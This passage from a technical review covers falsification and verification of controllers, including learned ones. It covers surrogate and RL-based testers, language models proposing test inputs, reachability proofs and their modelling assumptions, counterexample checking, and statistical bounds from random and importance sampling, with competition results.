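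FReaK also combines surrogates and reachability. It learns a surrogate whose dynamics are linear after a change of variables, computes its reachable sets and solves for the run with the lowest robustness value. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' comparison of the tools from the 2025 competition, FReaK did best on 20 of 21 requirements, so white-box methods can work well on a learned model.

The tool FalCAuN learns a Mealy machine, a model with finitely many states in which the current state and input determine the output and the next state. To make this possible, FalCAuN allows only a few input values. For the transmission, it sets the throttle to 0, 50 or 100 and the brake to 0 or 325, which gives six choices every two seconds. Ten choices in a row allow about 60 million sequences, but a model checker, a program that examines every path through a finite machine, can cover them all without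 simulating the car.

In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020), when the model checker finds a violation, FalCAuN runs that input on the real simulator. If the simulator does not violate the requirement, the run shows where the machine is wrong, and FalCAuN corrects it. If the machine satisfies the requirement, FalCAuN looks for inputs on which the machine and the simulator behave differently. Any input that makes the simulator violate the requirement must be one of these, so FalCAuN searches for low robustness values instead of testing at random.

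Most falsification tools discard what they have learned when they move on to another requirement. FalCAuN can reuse the machine it has learned, because that machine describes the system rather than the requirement. In Waga's experiments, the best version of FalCAuN found violations of more requirements on average than the established tool Breach, and its advantage in the number of simulations needed grew with the number of requirements. Its main weakness is that it allows only a few input values, so it cannot find a violation that needs a throttle of 35 per cent if that value is not among them. It also cannot handle time limits much shorter than the interval between its input choices.

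### Reinforcement learning as the tester

Most of these methods fix the whole input signal before a run starts. A tester trained by reinforcement learning can instead choose each segment after observing how the system responded to the previous one. For example, it can react to the car changing gear. Only the tester learns. The system under test stays the same, and its controller need not be a neural network.

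Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, carried out an early test of this idea on the automatic transmission, whose gear-shifting controller does not learn. At each step, the tester observes the speed, engine speed and gear, and chooses the throttle and brake. It then receives the reward

e^(−r) − 1

where r is the robustness value at that moment of the part of the formula inside "always". For the speed limit, r is 120 minus the current speed. A margin of 8 gives a reward of about −1.00, a margin of 3 gives −0.95, and a violation by 1 gives 1.72.

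Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the rewards, but a single bad moment is enough to violate an "always" requirement. The exponential makes the worst moment dominate the sum, so a tester that maximises the sum roughly minimises the smallest margin. However, the reward is almost flat far from a violation. Margins of 20 and 100 both give −1 to eight decimal places, so the tester can hardly distinguish them unless somebody rescales the signals.

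The tester also needs its reward immediately, but some formulas refer to the future. For example, a formula may require first gear to stay engaged for the next second, which can't be checked yet. Akazaki and colleagues therefore delay the evaluation, so that the reward at each step is for the moment one second earlier.

They compared two learning algorithms, A3C and DDQN, with simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method. A3C trains several copies of the tester in parallel. DDQN estimates the future reward of each possible action and picks the highest. Each method had 20 attempts per requirement and at most 200 simulations per attempt. The table gives the share of attempts that found a violation for four of the nine requirements:

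| Requirement | A3C | DDQN | Simulated annealing | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ7: speed limit | 65% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| φ9: limit on high engine speed outside fourth gear | 95% | 100% | 15% | 5% |
| φ3: gear changes | 75% | 5% | 20% | 85% |
| φ4: first gear stays engaged | 75% | 10% | 20% | 85% |

On φ7, DDQN needed a median of 63 simulations to find a violation, while simulated annealing and cross-entropy used all 200 in every attempt and found none. On φ3, however, DDQN found a violation in only one of 20 attempts, while cross-entropy found one in 17.

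Akazaki and colleagues attribute DDQN's failure on φ3 and φ4 to its tendency to choose extreme actions, which don't violate these requirements. The same tendency probably helped on φ7, since full throttle is the obvious way to break a speed limit. The 100 per cent result may therefore be due less to reacting during the run than to a preference for extremes, which simpler methods can also have. The study did not compare DDQN with a search of extreme values, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

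Two features of the experiment also favour good results. Akazaki and colleagues tried segments of 1, 5 and 10 seconds and reported the best length for each algorithm and requirement. A tester with a new system would need extra runs to find that length. With one-second segments, the two learning algorithms did badly on φ7, φ8 and φ9 and had not finished after five days. Akazaki and colleagues also wrote these three requirements themselves, while the other six came from an existing benchmark, though the learning algorithms did well on several of those too.

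CRLFal, which took part in the 2026 competition, changes the reward by monitoring the unfinished run and rewarding the tester at each step according to how much the system's current behaviour contributes to violating the requirement. By contrast, the robustness value of a whole formula may not show which moment mattered. For example, once the car has peaked at 117, the value for the run so far stays at 3 until the car exceeds 117. Nested time windows make it even harder to tell which action brought the run closer to a violation.

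CRLFal also uses DDPG, whose actor network can output any throttle between 0 and 100, whereas DDQN picks from a list. Even with a limit of 100 simulations per trial, CRLFal found a violation of the transmission's speed requirement in every trial. The competition did not include a version of CRLFal with an ordinary robustness reward, so we can't tell from its results how much of this success comes from the causal information.

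Unlike the other methods, reinforcement learning requires the tester to train two networks while it searches. This training is wasted if violations are easy to find. On φ5, another of the gear requirements, all four methods in the 2018 study found a violation in every attempt, with medians of one or two simulations.

### Language models as proposers

The language model in GLLMPro starts with prior knowledge of cars, whereas a numerical optimiser has no information before its first simulation. GLLMPro gives the model the requirement, the signal names, the input ranges and the robustness values of earlier runs, and prompts it for up to eight new inputs with short reasons. A separate program discards any inputs that are malformed, out of range or repeated before GLLMPro runs the simulator.

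Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool, LLM-Falsifier, asks a language model for one input at a time and shows it the ten latest runs, along with the system's outputs and a "critical time", the moment that determined the robustness value. For a speed limit, the critical time is when the car was fastest, but it is less obvious for nested operators. If x has to reach zero at some point in every time window, the tool first finds the worst window and then the moment in it when x came closest to zero.

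They tested how much this information helps by adding it in stages to the prompt of GPT-5 nano, a small model. When the prompt contained only unnamed inputs and robustness values, GPT-5 nano found an input that broke the transmission's speed limit in nine of ten trials, after 25.2 simulations on average. When the prompt also named the signals and stated the requirement, it succeeded in all ten trials, after an average of 1.4 simulations. The critical time and output values helped most on the requirements that link engine speed and car speed.

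The extra information could also mislead the model. One requirement for a line of five cars contains several nested conditions on the gaps between them. Without names, GPT-5 nano found a violation in all ten trials, after an average of 12 simulations. With names and the requirement, it succeeded in only five trials, after an average of 59 simulations. With the full prompt, it succeeded in seven. Familiar words seem to help when they point to the right action but hurt when the connection is indirect.

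With the stronger GPT-5 mini, LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 competition's tools, although it had at most 100 simulations per trial and they had 1,500. It never found a violation of the requirements that first and fourth gear stay engaged. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute this to the flat robustness values, which give a language model as little information as they give any other optimiser.

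A search that uses fewer simulations isn't always faster. Each step with GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds on the transmission, which Formica and colleagues could simulate in 0.36 seconds. For one of the requirements that link engine speed and car speed, LLM-Falsifier and random testing both succeeded in every trial. LLM-Falsifier needed 4.8 simulations on average, or about six and a half minutes. Random testing needed 185, which would take about one minute at Formica and colleagues' speed. If each simulation took an hour, LLM-Falsifier would need about five hours and random testing almost eight days.

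## What a proof, a counterexample and an unsuccessful search establish

Checking a controller can end with a proof, a counterexample, or a search that used up its simulations without finding a violation. A proof or counterexample gives a definite answer about a model of the machine, but the real machine may behave differently. An unsuccessful search leaves the question open even for the model. Random testing, for example, never found a violation of the transmission car's speed limit in the 2026 competition, but CRLFal found one in every trial.

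### A proof covers the model

In the pendulum benchmark, the pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright. The controller has half a second to bring this angle below 1 radian and must then keep it between 0 and 1 for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took about four seconds or less to prove that the controller does this when it updates every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies.

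The tool immrax supports only controllers that update continuously. Sasaki and colleagues report that, with continuous updates, a pendulum that starts at the largest angle and the highest speed is still outside the range after half a second.

Both results are correct because they are about different models. If the real control computer updates every 0.05 seconds, the proofs apply. If it updates every millisecond, the pendulum may behave more like immrax's model and miss the deadline, so a faster computer could violate a requirement that a slower one meets. The same assumption affects immrax's proofs. Its proof for the cruise control benchmark, for example, is about a controller that updates continuously rather than every 0.1 seconds.

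The pendulum model also has no friction, and its gravity is set to 1, which is about a tenth of Earth's gravity if the units are metres and seconds. None of the three proofs covers a pendulum with friction in its joint or one in an ordinary laboratory.

A proof may also cover only some kinds of disturbance. In one benchmark, a small unknown error affects a wheeled robot's acceleration. JuliaReach's developers modelled this error as a constant, so their proof covers every constant error in the allowed range but not an error that changes during the run.

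Engineers can make a proof cover more cases by including their uncertainty in the model. A simple way is to treat an uncertain parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, as Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) describe in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. If the docking spacecraft's mass could be anywhere from 11 to 13 kilograms, the mass m would become a fifth state variable with m' = 0 and a starting range of [11, 13]. The proof would then cover every constant mass in that range, but it would be harder to find because the initial set is larger. It would still not cover a spacecraft that gets lighter as it burns fuel.

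A correctly calculated safety guarantee can fail if one of its parameters is wrong. Dietrich and colleagues took a set of starting states from which a car can brake in time to avoid hitting the one ahead, calculated for braking at 8 metres per second squared. They then simulated the cars with braking at only 3 metres per second squared. About 0.85 per cent of starts in the set led to a collision, and these lay close to its edge. The stopping-distance barrier B = v²/(2b) − d also depends on the assumed braking, b. At 20 metres per second, the stopping distance is 25 metres with the stronger braking and about 67 metres with the weaker. A car 30 metres from an obstacle is therefore safe according to the proof but cannot stop in time with the weaker braking.

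A proof with a margin can tolerate some error in the model. Suppose each quantity h in an STL formula differs between the model and the machine by at most e at every moment. The robustness value is computed from these quantities using only minima, maxima and changes of sign, none of which can enlarge the difference, so it also differs by at most e. If every run of the model has a robustness value above e, the machine meets the requirement too. In the docking benchmark, the starting margin limits this tolerance to about 0.007 metres per second. Engineers also have to establish e, and comparing the model with recorded flights gives the error only on those flights.

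### Replaying a counterexample

A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, because anyone with the simulator can replay it. In the falsification competition, teams run their tools on their own computers, with different versions of the simulation software. They submit the initial conditions and input signal for each claimed violation. Since 2021, the organisers have checked that each input is within the allowed ranges, that the run violates the requirement, and that the reported robustness value agrees with the verdict. Khandait and colleagues say these checks are meant to catch technical and human errors, and that they had no reason to suspect cheating.

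Tools sometimes report violations that a separate check does not confirm. One requirement for the line of five cars is that every 30-second window must contain the start of a five-second stretch in which the gap between the last two cars stays at 8 or more. FalCAuN reported a violation in all ten trials, but the organisers' checker did not confirm them. Khandait and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in set-up, including the fact that FalCAuN evaluates requirements only at separate instants.

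For this benchmark, the instants are five seconds apart. Suppose the gap is at least 8 from second 11 to second 19 and smaller at all other times in the window. The gap stays large enough for eight seconds, so the window meets the requirement. But at the instants checked, the gap is large enough only at second 15 and too small at seconds 10 and 20. The check therefore finds no five-second stretch with a large enough gap at both ends, and reports a violation that never happened. FalCAuN can also use the highest and lowest values between instants, which prevents this error for simple formulas but not for nested ones like this one.

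A rounding error caused another disagreement. In a fuel control benchmark, the throttle angle must stay below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO's inputs were just below that limit, but the file format rounded them to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected them as invalid. The checker also failed to confirm any of the 20 violations that Part-X reported for two requirements of the same benchmark. A failed check removes the evidence of a violation, but it doesn't show that the system is safe.

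### Violations that exist only in the simulator

A confirmed counterexample proves that the simulated system violates the requirement, although the real machine may not. In the immrax run, for example, the violation disappears when the controller updates every 0.05 seconds. Numerical errors can also create violations, so CORA repeats a violating run with reachability analysis. This rules out errors in solving the equations, but the equations themselves may still be wrong.

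A larger violation in simulation is stronger evidence that the machine fails too. If the robustness values of the simulator and the machine differ by at most e, a simulated value below −e means that the machine also fails. In the transmission example from the first section, full throttle takes the car to a speed of 120.2 and gives a value of −0.2. An error of 0.2 per cent in the simulated speed could account for this violation. A run that reached 130 would be much harder to attribute to simulator error, so it can be worth continuing the search after a narrow violation.

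Engineers can also look for the cause of a failure. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes simulated tests of a commercial self-driving truck system, with noise added to its perceived positions of other road users. Ordinary random testing found no failures, but two search methods found some. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a set of data varies, to group the noise in the failing runs into a few patterns. They traced these patterns to specific flaws in the perception system. Engineers can check the truck's real software for such flaws instead of relying on the simulator alone.

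### What a set of safe random runs shows

According to *Inside the Box* (Khandait, 2022), a search that finds no violation often establishes nothing about a black-box system. Random testing is an exception, because a tester who draws every input independently from the same distribution can calculate a bound.

Let p be the probability that one such run violates the requirement. The probability that N runs are all safe is then (1 − p)^N. If p were 0.2 per cent, 1,500 safe runs would have a probability of 0.998^1500, or about 5 per cent, and a larger p would make them even less likely. After 1,500 safe runs, the tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 0.2 per cent. The general bound for N safe runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N.

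| Independent runs, all safe | Upper bound on p, 95% confidence | Time at 0.36 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 36 seconds |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 9 minutes |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 90 minutes |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 34 years |

Sakano and colleagues recorded 100 runs of their racing policy. Even if every run had succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would only have been 3 per cent. Sakano and colleagues state that their method does not address rare events.

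Dietrich and colleagues give a general formula that also covers cases where some runs fail. For k violations, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is the largest violation probability p that would still give k or fewer violations at least 5 per cent of the time. One violation in 1,500 runs raises the bound from 0.2 to about 0.32 per cent.

The 95 per cent confidence level means that if p is 0.2 per cent or more, at most 5 per cent of such tests will find no violation. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. A bound of 0.2 per cent also allows up to 2,000 failures a day in a fleet that makes a million trips a day.

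The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester draws the inputs. The car in the earlier example breaks its limit only if the throttle is above 95 per cent in all four segments, which happens in one uniformly random run in 160,000. If the tester instead draws one setting and holds it for the whole run, the same car breaks its limit in one run in 20. Uniformly random inputs are convenient for testing, but they don't resemble the way most people drive.

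The starting states matter in the same way. All the docking controller's sampled runs that started near the benchmark's initial set were safe, but some that started further out were unsafe.

### Why the bound fails for a guided search

An optimiser uses earlier results to choose each input, so its runs aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution. Suppose an input is a single number from 0 to 1, only inputs above 0.99 violate the requirement, and the robustness value has a shallow dip at 0.2. An optimiser that starts at 0.3 may move into the dip and spend the rest of its 1,500 simulations there. None of them violates the requirement, so the formula gives a bound of 0.2 per cent on the probability of a violation, but that probability is 1 per cent under uniform sampling.

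If the optimiser restarts from a new random point every 100 simulations, the 15 starting points are independent draws. The tester can apply the formula to those, which gives a bound of 18 per cent. The other 1,485 simulations may well have provided more information about the system, but the formula can't include it.

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) point out in *Part-X* that falsification tools are fast because they choose their samples cleverly, and that this makes an unsuccessful search hard to interpret. Repeating the search doesn't solve the problem. If ten independent searches all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that the search succeeds less than 26 per cent of the time. A violation may still exist that the search is bad at finding, as ATheNA was with the transmission's speed limit.

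### Importance sampling for rare failures

Random testing also takes many runs to estimate the probability of a rare failure. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the usual rule that estimating a probability near 10^−r with an error of 10 per cent takes about 10^(r+2) runs, enough to see about 100 failures. For the car that fails once in 160,000 runs, that is about 16 million runs.

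Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for this. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution q instead of the original distribution p, and counts each failure as p(x)/q(x), the ratio of the input x's probability densities under the two distributions. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) calls these ratios importance weights and notes that researchers often use a surrogate model to choose q.

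For the car, the tester could draw half of all throttle settings from above 95 per cent. Such settings are then ten times as common as under uniform sampling, so each gets a weight of 1/10, and a run with four of them gets a weight of 1/10,000. One run in 16 now fails. In 1,600 runs, the tester can expect 100 failures, which gives an estimate of

(100 × 1/10,000) / 1,600 = 1/160,000

This is the correct probability, with about the same error as ordinary sampling would give after 16 million runs.

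The method works here because the tester already knows where the failures are. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the method can fail when the new distribution does not cover the original one well enough. Suppose a second fault makes the car fail when all four throttle settings are below 5 per cent. Under uniform sampling this failure is as likely as the first, but the new distribution produces it only once in about two million runs. The 1,600 runs would almost certainly miss it, so the estimate would be half the true value, and nothing in the results would reveal the error.

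Dietrich and colleagues limit this risk by mixing the two distributions. They draw a share α of the inputs from the region where they expect failures and the rest from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). Weighted failures don't follow the formula for random testing, so they derive a different upper bound on the failure probability:

Z + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7W·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

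Here Z is the average over all runs, counting a safe run as zero and a failure as its weight. V is the variance of those values, and 1 − β is the confidence level. The bound holds even if the guess about where failures occur is wrong, though a bad guess makes it less useful. A tester can therefore find a suspicious region with any search, fix the mixture, and then draw new independent runs for the bound.

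The tester must know the original distribution and be able to calculate both densities to use the formula. Certifying very small probabilities also still takes many runs. At 95 per cent confidence, the last term alone is about 8.6W/N, even if no run fails. Since W is at least 1, a bound of one in a billion needs more than eight billion runs, compared with three billion for plain random testing.

The advantage of importance sampling appears when failures do occur. Dietrich and colleagues tested a quadrotor whose conventional controller has to keep its height within a given range. They ran a million simulations and set β to one in a million. Importance sampling bounded the failure probability at 1.38 per cent and plain random sampling at 1.43 per cent, while the true value was about 1.37 per cent. The improvement is small, partly because their model of the failure region missed some failures.

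### Part-X and its bounds

Pedrielli and colleagues designed Part-X to search for violations and estimate what share of the input space violates the requirement. Under uniform sampling, this share equals the probability p. Part-X divides the input space into boxes, simulates some inputs in each, and fits a Gaussian process to their robustness values. If the model's range of plausible robustness values for a box is entirely above zero, Part-X labels the box as safe. If the range is entirely below zero, it labels the box as violating. Otherwise, it splits the box in two and repeats the process. It also keeps testing labelled boxes and withdraws a label if new results contradict it.

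The method assumes that the same input always gives the same run and that the robustness value is continuous within small regions. The calculated uncertainty is right only if the Gaussian process describes the robustness values well.

In the 2026 competition, only Part-X reported bounds of this kind. Khandait and colleagues publish them without analysing them in depth. Random testing provides a check on the bounds, at least where the rules fixed the shape of the input signals and both methods searched the same space. The counts in the last column assume that each random trial ended at its first violation or after 1,500 simulations.

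| Requirement | Trials in which Part-X found a violation | Part-X's 95% bounds on the violating share | Violations in random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays within its speed limit | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.056% | 0 in 15,000 runs |
| Engine stays within its speed limit | 10 of 10 | 11.6% to 27.7% | 10 in 188 runs (5%) |
| Second gear stays engaged | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 10 in 741 runs (1.3%) |
| Five cars keep their distances | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 6 in about 8,400 runs (0.07%) |
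| Last two cars regularly have a large gap | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0 in 15,000 runs |

Only the bounds for the car's speed limit fit the other evidence. For second gear and the five cars, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero after finding violations itself, and random testing also found violations. Part-X also gave an upper bound of zero for the gap between the last two cars, although CRLFal found confirmed violations of that requirement in 8 of 10 trials. On a model of an F-16 fighter that must avoid hitting the ground, Part-X found no violation and gave an upper bound of zero, while four other methods each reported violations in all 10 trials. The organisers' checker does not yet support that model, so those violations are unconfirmed.

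The flat robustness values of the gear requirements may explain the result for second gear. Suppose all the inputs Part-X tries in a box score 0.5. Part-X estimates the variance of the Gaussian process from the differences between the scores, so its estimate is zero. The model then predicts 0.5 everywhere in the box with zero uncertainty, and Part-X labels the box as safe even if a small part of it violates the requirement.

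The bounds also apply only to the chosen shape of input signal. For the first-gear requirement, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero when the inputs were smooth curves. Even a correct bound for those curves would not cover signals that jump, and about one in 20 random runs with such signals violates the requirement.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds for any controller and any distribution of runs, so it needs no model of the robustness values. Suppose a tester records the robustness values of 1,499 independent runs and then makes one more run from the same distribution. Each of the 1,500 runs is equally likely to have the lowest value, so the new run has at least a 1,499 in 1,500 chance, or about 99.93 per cent, of scoring no lower than the lowest recorded value.

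This result is a different kind of guarantee from the 0.2 per cent bound for the same number of runs, so its smaller figure does not make it stronger. The 1 in 1,500 is an average over all the sets of 1,499 runs that the tester might have recorded. If the recorded set happened to contain unusually few bad runs, the true risk for the next run would be higher than 1 in 1,500. The 0.2 per cent bound allows for such bad luck in all but 5 per cent of tests.

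Researchers have begun to apply the method to controllers. *Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems under Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) uses it to give groups of agents a guaranteed probability of meeting STL requirements despite random disturbances. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines it with symbolic verification for systems that rely on perception. Pedrielli and colleagues describe an earlier falsification method that divides the input space into regions, as Part-X does, but uses conformal regression to bound the robustness values in each region. That method needs the sampling distribution as an input, and the choice of distribution can affect how well it works.

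Basic conformal prediction also requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The guarantee doesn't apply to an input chosen by an optimiser, to drivers who behave differently from those in the test, or to a policy retrained since the recordings.

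## The argument for treating learned controllers as black boxes

A tester who has a policy's weights can still ignore them and only run the policy. The argument for doing this with controllers trained by reinforcement learning has five premises:

1. At the sizes in use, knowing the weights does not make the closed loop simple enough to analyse.
2. The plant often exists only as a simulator, which the developers needed for training anyway.
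3. The size of the network affects a black-box test only through the cost of running the network.
4. The same test still works after retraining or a change of architecture.
5. Before deployment, developers need to find failures more than they need anything else.

The premises can fail separately. For example, a system may be impossible to verify and also very hard to test.

### What the weights are worth

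Elimelech and colleagues defend the first premise in the 2026 version of their paper. They accept that reachability analysis works for some neural controllers, but only those with few inputs or an architecture that a tool can exploit. Their own controller steers a simulated car along a winding track using a 5,000-pixel image (100 by 50), while no controller in the 2026 verification competition had more than 12 inputs. To follow a set of car positions through one control period, a tool would have to bound every image the sensor could produce from those positions, and then the network's response to all of them.

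Many learned controllers are much smaller, and tools have proved some of them safe, including the competition's cruise controller. JuliaReach verified even the docking policy for a smaller set of initial states, so the network's size was not the main obstacle there. Developers can also train policies to be easier to verify.

The premise is therefore weakest where it refers to size. It is more convincing for controllers that read images, for robots that touch things, and for requirements that cover hundreds of control periods.

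A team with a small network and a known plant should also attempt a proof on its own system before assuming that a proof can't work. Once somebody has written the plant's equations in the tool's format, a failed attempt takes little time. The two failed attempts on the full docking benchmark took less than two minutes each.

If an attempt to verify the controller fails, falsification is still possible. Manganaris and colleagues point out that a search for one run that violates the requirement does not have to be exhaustive, so it needs fewer assumptions about the system, the controller and the requirement. The search can still use the network's weights for guidance without having to prove anything.

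### The simulator as the only model of the plant

The second premise fits much of the research on learned controllers. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) trained controllers for nine industrial systems, including a wind turbine, a chemical reactor and a parking assistant. Each system is a model of between 56 and 919 blocks in Simulink, a program in which engineers build systems by connecting blocks on a diagram. A black-box tester can run these models as they are, whereas a white-box tester would have to translate each diagram into equations that a verification tool accepts and then show that the translation is faithful.

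A simulator also helps test controllers that rely on cameras. A tester can't feed the car in Elimelech and colleagues' study an arbitrary series of images, because each image depends on where the car is, which depends on its earlier commands. The tester instead chooses the surroundings by placing three round obstacles on the track, and the simulator generates the images as the car drives. A test fails if the car hits an obstacle or leaves the track.

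The search builds a tree of obstacle layouts. About four times out of five, it picks the layout in which the car came closest to a collision. Otherwise it picks the one most similar to a random layout, so it keeps exploring. It then shifts some obstacles and simulates the new layout. The car drives exactly as before until the change comes into view, so the simulator can skip the steps before that point. If a run has 60 control steps and the moved obstacle first comes into view at step 40, only the last 20 steps need simulating.

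Elimelech and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times on three lengths of track. The table shows the average number of tests, with control steps in brackets, before the first failure:

| Track | Random layouts | Bayesian optimisation | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 84 (3,009) | 59 (2,199) | 57 (1,766) |
| Medium | 182 (11,564) | 123 (7,901) | 96 (4,703) |
| Long | 240 (21,726) | 156 (14,411) | 110 (7,518) |

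On the long track, the tree search needed less than half as many tests as random layouts and about a third as many control steps. It required some knowledge of the task, in the form of measures of how close the car came to a collision and how similar two layouts are. A version with neither measure needed 117 tests on the short track, more than random layouts, and 195 on the long track, somewhat fewer than random layouts.

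The main weakness of this premise is that tests in the training simulator share its errors. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, reinforcement learning may find a policy that corners too fast for real tyres, and tests in the same simulator will not reveal the problem. A tester whose only model is the one used for training has no independent way to check that model.

Some developers can test on a real machine. Sakano and colleagues tried a retrained policy on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and report a 27 per cent improvement in how often it met a requirement for smooth driving. Such a test can expose a simulator's errors but covers far fewer situations than simulation.

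The premise also doesn't apply to every plant. Engineers know the equations for docking spacecraft, cars that follow one another, and small quadrotors. They may still prefer a simulator for these systems, but it isn't the only model they have.

### The cost of running a network

The third premise is easy to check with arithmetic. The docking network has about 67,600 weights and biases, and computing each command takes about that many multiplications. A 40-second run needs 40 commands, or about 2.7 million multiplications. A laptop can do the roughly 4 billion needed for 1,500 runs in seconds. A network a thousand times larger would need a thousand times as many multiplications, but in a white-box method that splits cases exactly, each additional neuron that could be on or off can double the work.

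A neural controller can take less time to test than the conventional controller it replaces. Song and colleagues' lane-keeping system originally used model predictive control, which predicts the car's motion and solves an optimisation problem to choose each command. Dividing their search times by the number of simulations gives about 8.4 seconds per run for that controller and about 1 second for the networks. In their cruise control system, the conventional controller was slightly faster, at 1.4 seconds per run compared with 1.5 to 2 seconds for the networks.

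Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that simulating the environment takes more computation than running neural networks, even in simulators that need fairly little. A network's size can still add to the computation indirectly, since a larger network may take camera images as input, which the simulator first has to render.

The larger problem is that the third premise concerns only the computing time for one run. A test campaign takes that time multiplied by the number of runs, which depends on how rare the failures are and how well the search finds them. A fast network with very rare failures can therefore take longer to test than a slow one that fails often.

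### When a trained policy rarely fails

In tests on random layouts, Elimelech and colleagues' driving policy failed after an average of at most a few hundred tests. Uesato and colleagues studied a much more reliable policy, which has to keep a simulated humanoid standing from a random starting pose. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

A random tester would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the training took, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fall. An ordinary random test of 1,500 episodes, the limit in the falsification competition, would have a 1.4 per cent chance of seeing one.

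Uesato and colleagues used earlier versions of the policy, which fell more often, to learn which starting poses were likely to make the final version fall. During the policy's training, they recorded each starting pose, the stage of training and whether the humanoid fell. They then trained a second network to use the pose and the stage to predict the probability of a fall. To test the final policy, they drew a batch of random poses, simulated only the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this with new batches until the humanoid fell.

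They also tried this on a simulated racing car, where a failure is a collision with a wall and the shape of the track varies. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, across five trained policies for each task:

| Task | Random testing | Guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

This is strong evidence that black-box tests can find rare failures, since the method never uses the policy's weights. But it needs the training records, which an outside tester may not have. It also assumes that the final policy fails in much the same situations as earlier versions of it. If the last stage of training introduces a new kind of failure, the predictor gives the tester no reason to look for it.

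*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further by using the training records to build a world model, which predicts step by step what the policy will observe and do next. For each proposed test, the world model generates several imagined runs and estimates the chance of failure. *DreamTest* then runs only the most promising tests in the real simulator, where each run can take tens of seconds. The imagined runs don't use the policy, because the world model has learned to imitate it.

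Xu and colleagues compared their method with earlier predictors on policies for parking, a humanoid and a small self-driving car. With the same number of simulator runs, their best combination of world model and search algorithm found 29, 22 and 79 per cent more new failures, respectively, than the best combination without the world model. They did not count repeats of known failures.

Testers without training records have less information to guide them. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) considers policies that are "almost flawless" and proposes testing the tasks that seem most difficult first, then spreading tests evenly over the input space if no failures are found. This is sensible when nobody knows where the failures are, but a one-in-110,000 failure is still hard to find this way.

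### A slightly looser requirement

A neural controller in the 2026 falsification competition shows how quickly failures can become rare. The controller holds a levitating magnet at a chosen height. The input is the target height, which can vary between 1 and 3 during a 40-second run. If the magnet is further from the target than

0.005 + β × target

then within two seconds it must begin a full second inside that tolerance. With a target of 2, the tolerance is 0.065 for β = 0.03 and 0.085 for β = 0.04.

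The competition also has a stricter requirement, called NNx, with the target kept between 1.95 and 2.05. The magnet must rise above 3.2 at some point in the first second, settle near 2 soon afterwards, and stay between 1.825 and 2.175 from two to three seconds into the run.

Khandait and colleagues report the following numbers of successful trials out of ten when each team could choose the shape of its input signals:

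| Requirement | Random testing | ARIsTEO | ForeSee | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.03 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| β = 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| NNx | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β at 0.03, random testing needed 38.6 runs on average to find a violation, so about 2.6 per cent of random inputs violated the requirement. ForeSee needed 72.9 runs and Part-X needed 15.2. The organisers confirmed all ten of ForeSee's successes but did not validate the ten from random testing.

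With β at 0.04, random testing found no violations in ten trials of up to 1,500 runs each. If its input signals had the same shape as before, the share that violated the requirement had fallen by a factor of more than a hundred, to below about 0.02 per cent. ForeSee still succeeded in nine trials, after an average of 326 runs. Low-compute runs were not enough here, and the choice of search algorithm mattered a great deal.

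The controller violates the requirement NNx, but no tool with a reported result found a violation when the rules let tools choose input signals freely. Another part of the competition fixed the input as three constant segments. There, random testing found violations in eight trials out of ten and GLLMPro found one in all ten, and the organisers confirmed them. The rules for freely chosen signals also allowed inputs with three constant segments, so every tool that missed the violations could have tested the inputs that cause them.

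The magnet controller derives from a MathWorks example of NARMA-L2, a design in which engineers train a network to predict the plant's behaviour and then rearrange it to compute commands. Because the controller did not come from reinforcement learning, the result is evidence about searches on neural controllers but not about how reinforcement learning affects those searches.

The competition's other neural controller regulates the pressure in a steam condenser with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. No tool found a violation with either kind of input, so it is still not known whether the controller is safe.

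### Learned controllers against conventional ones

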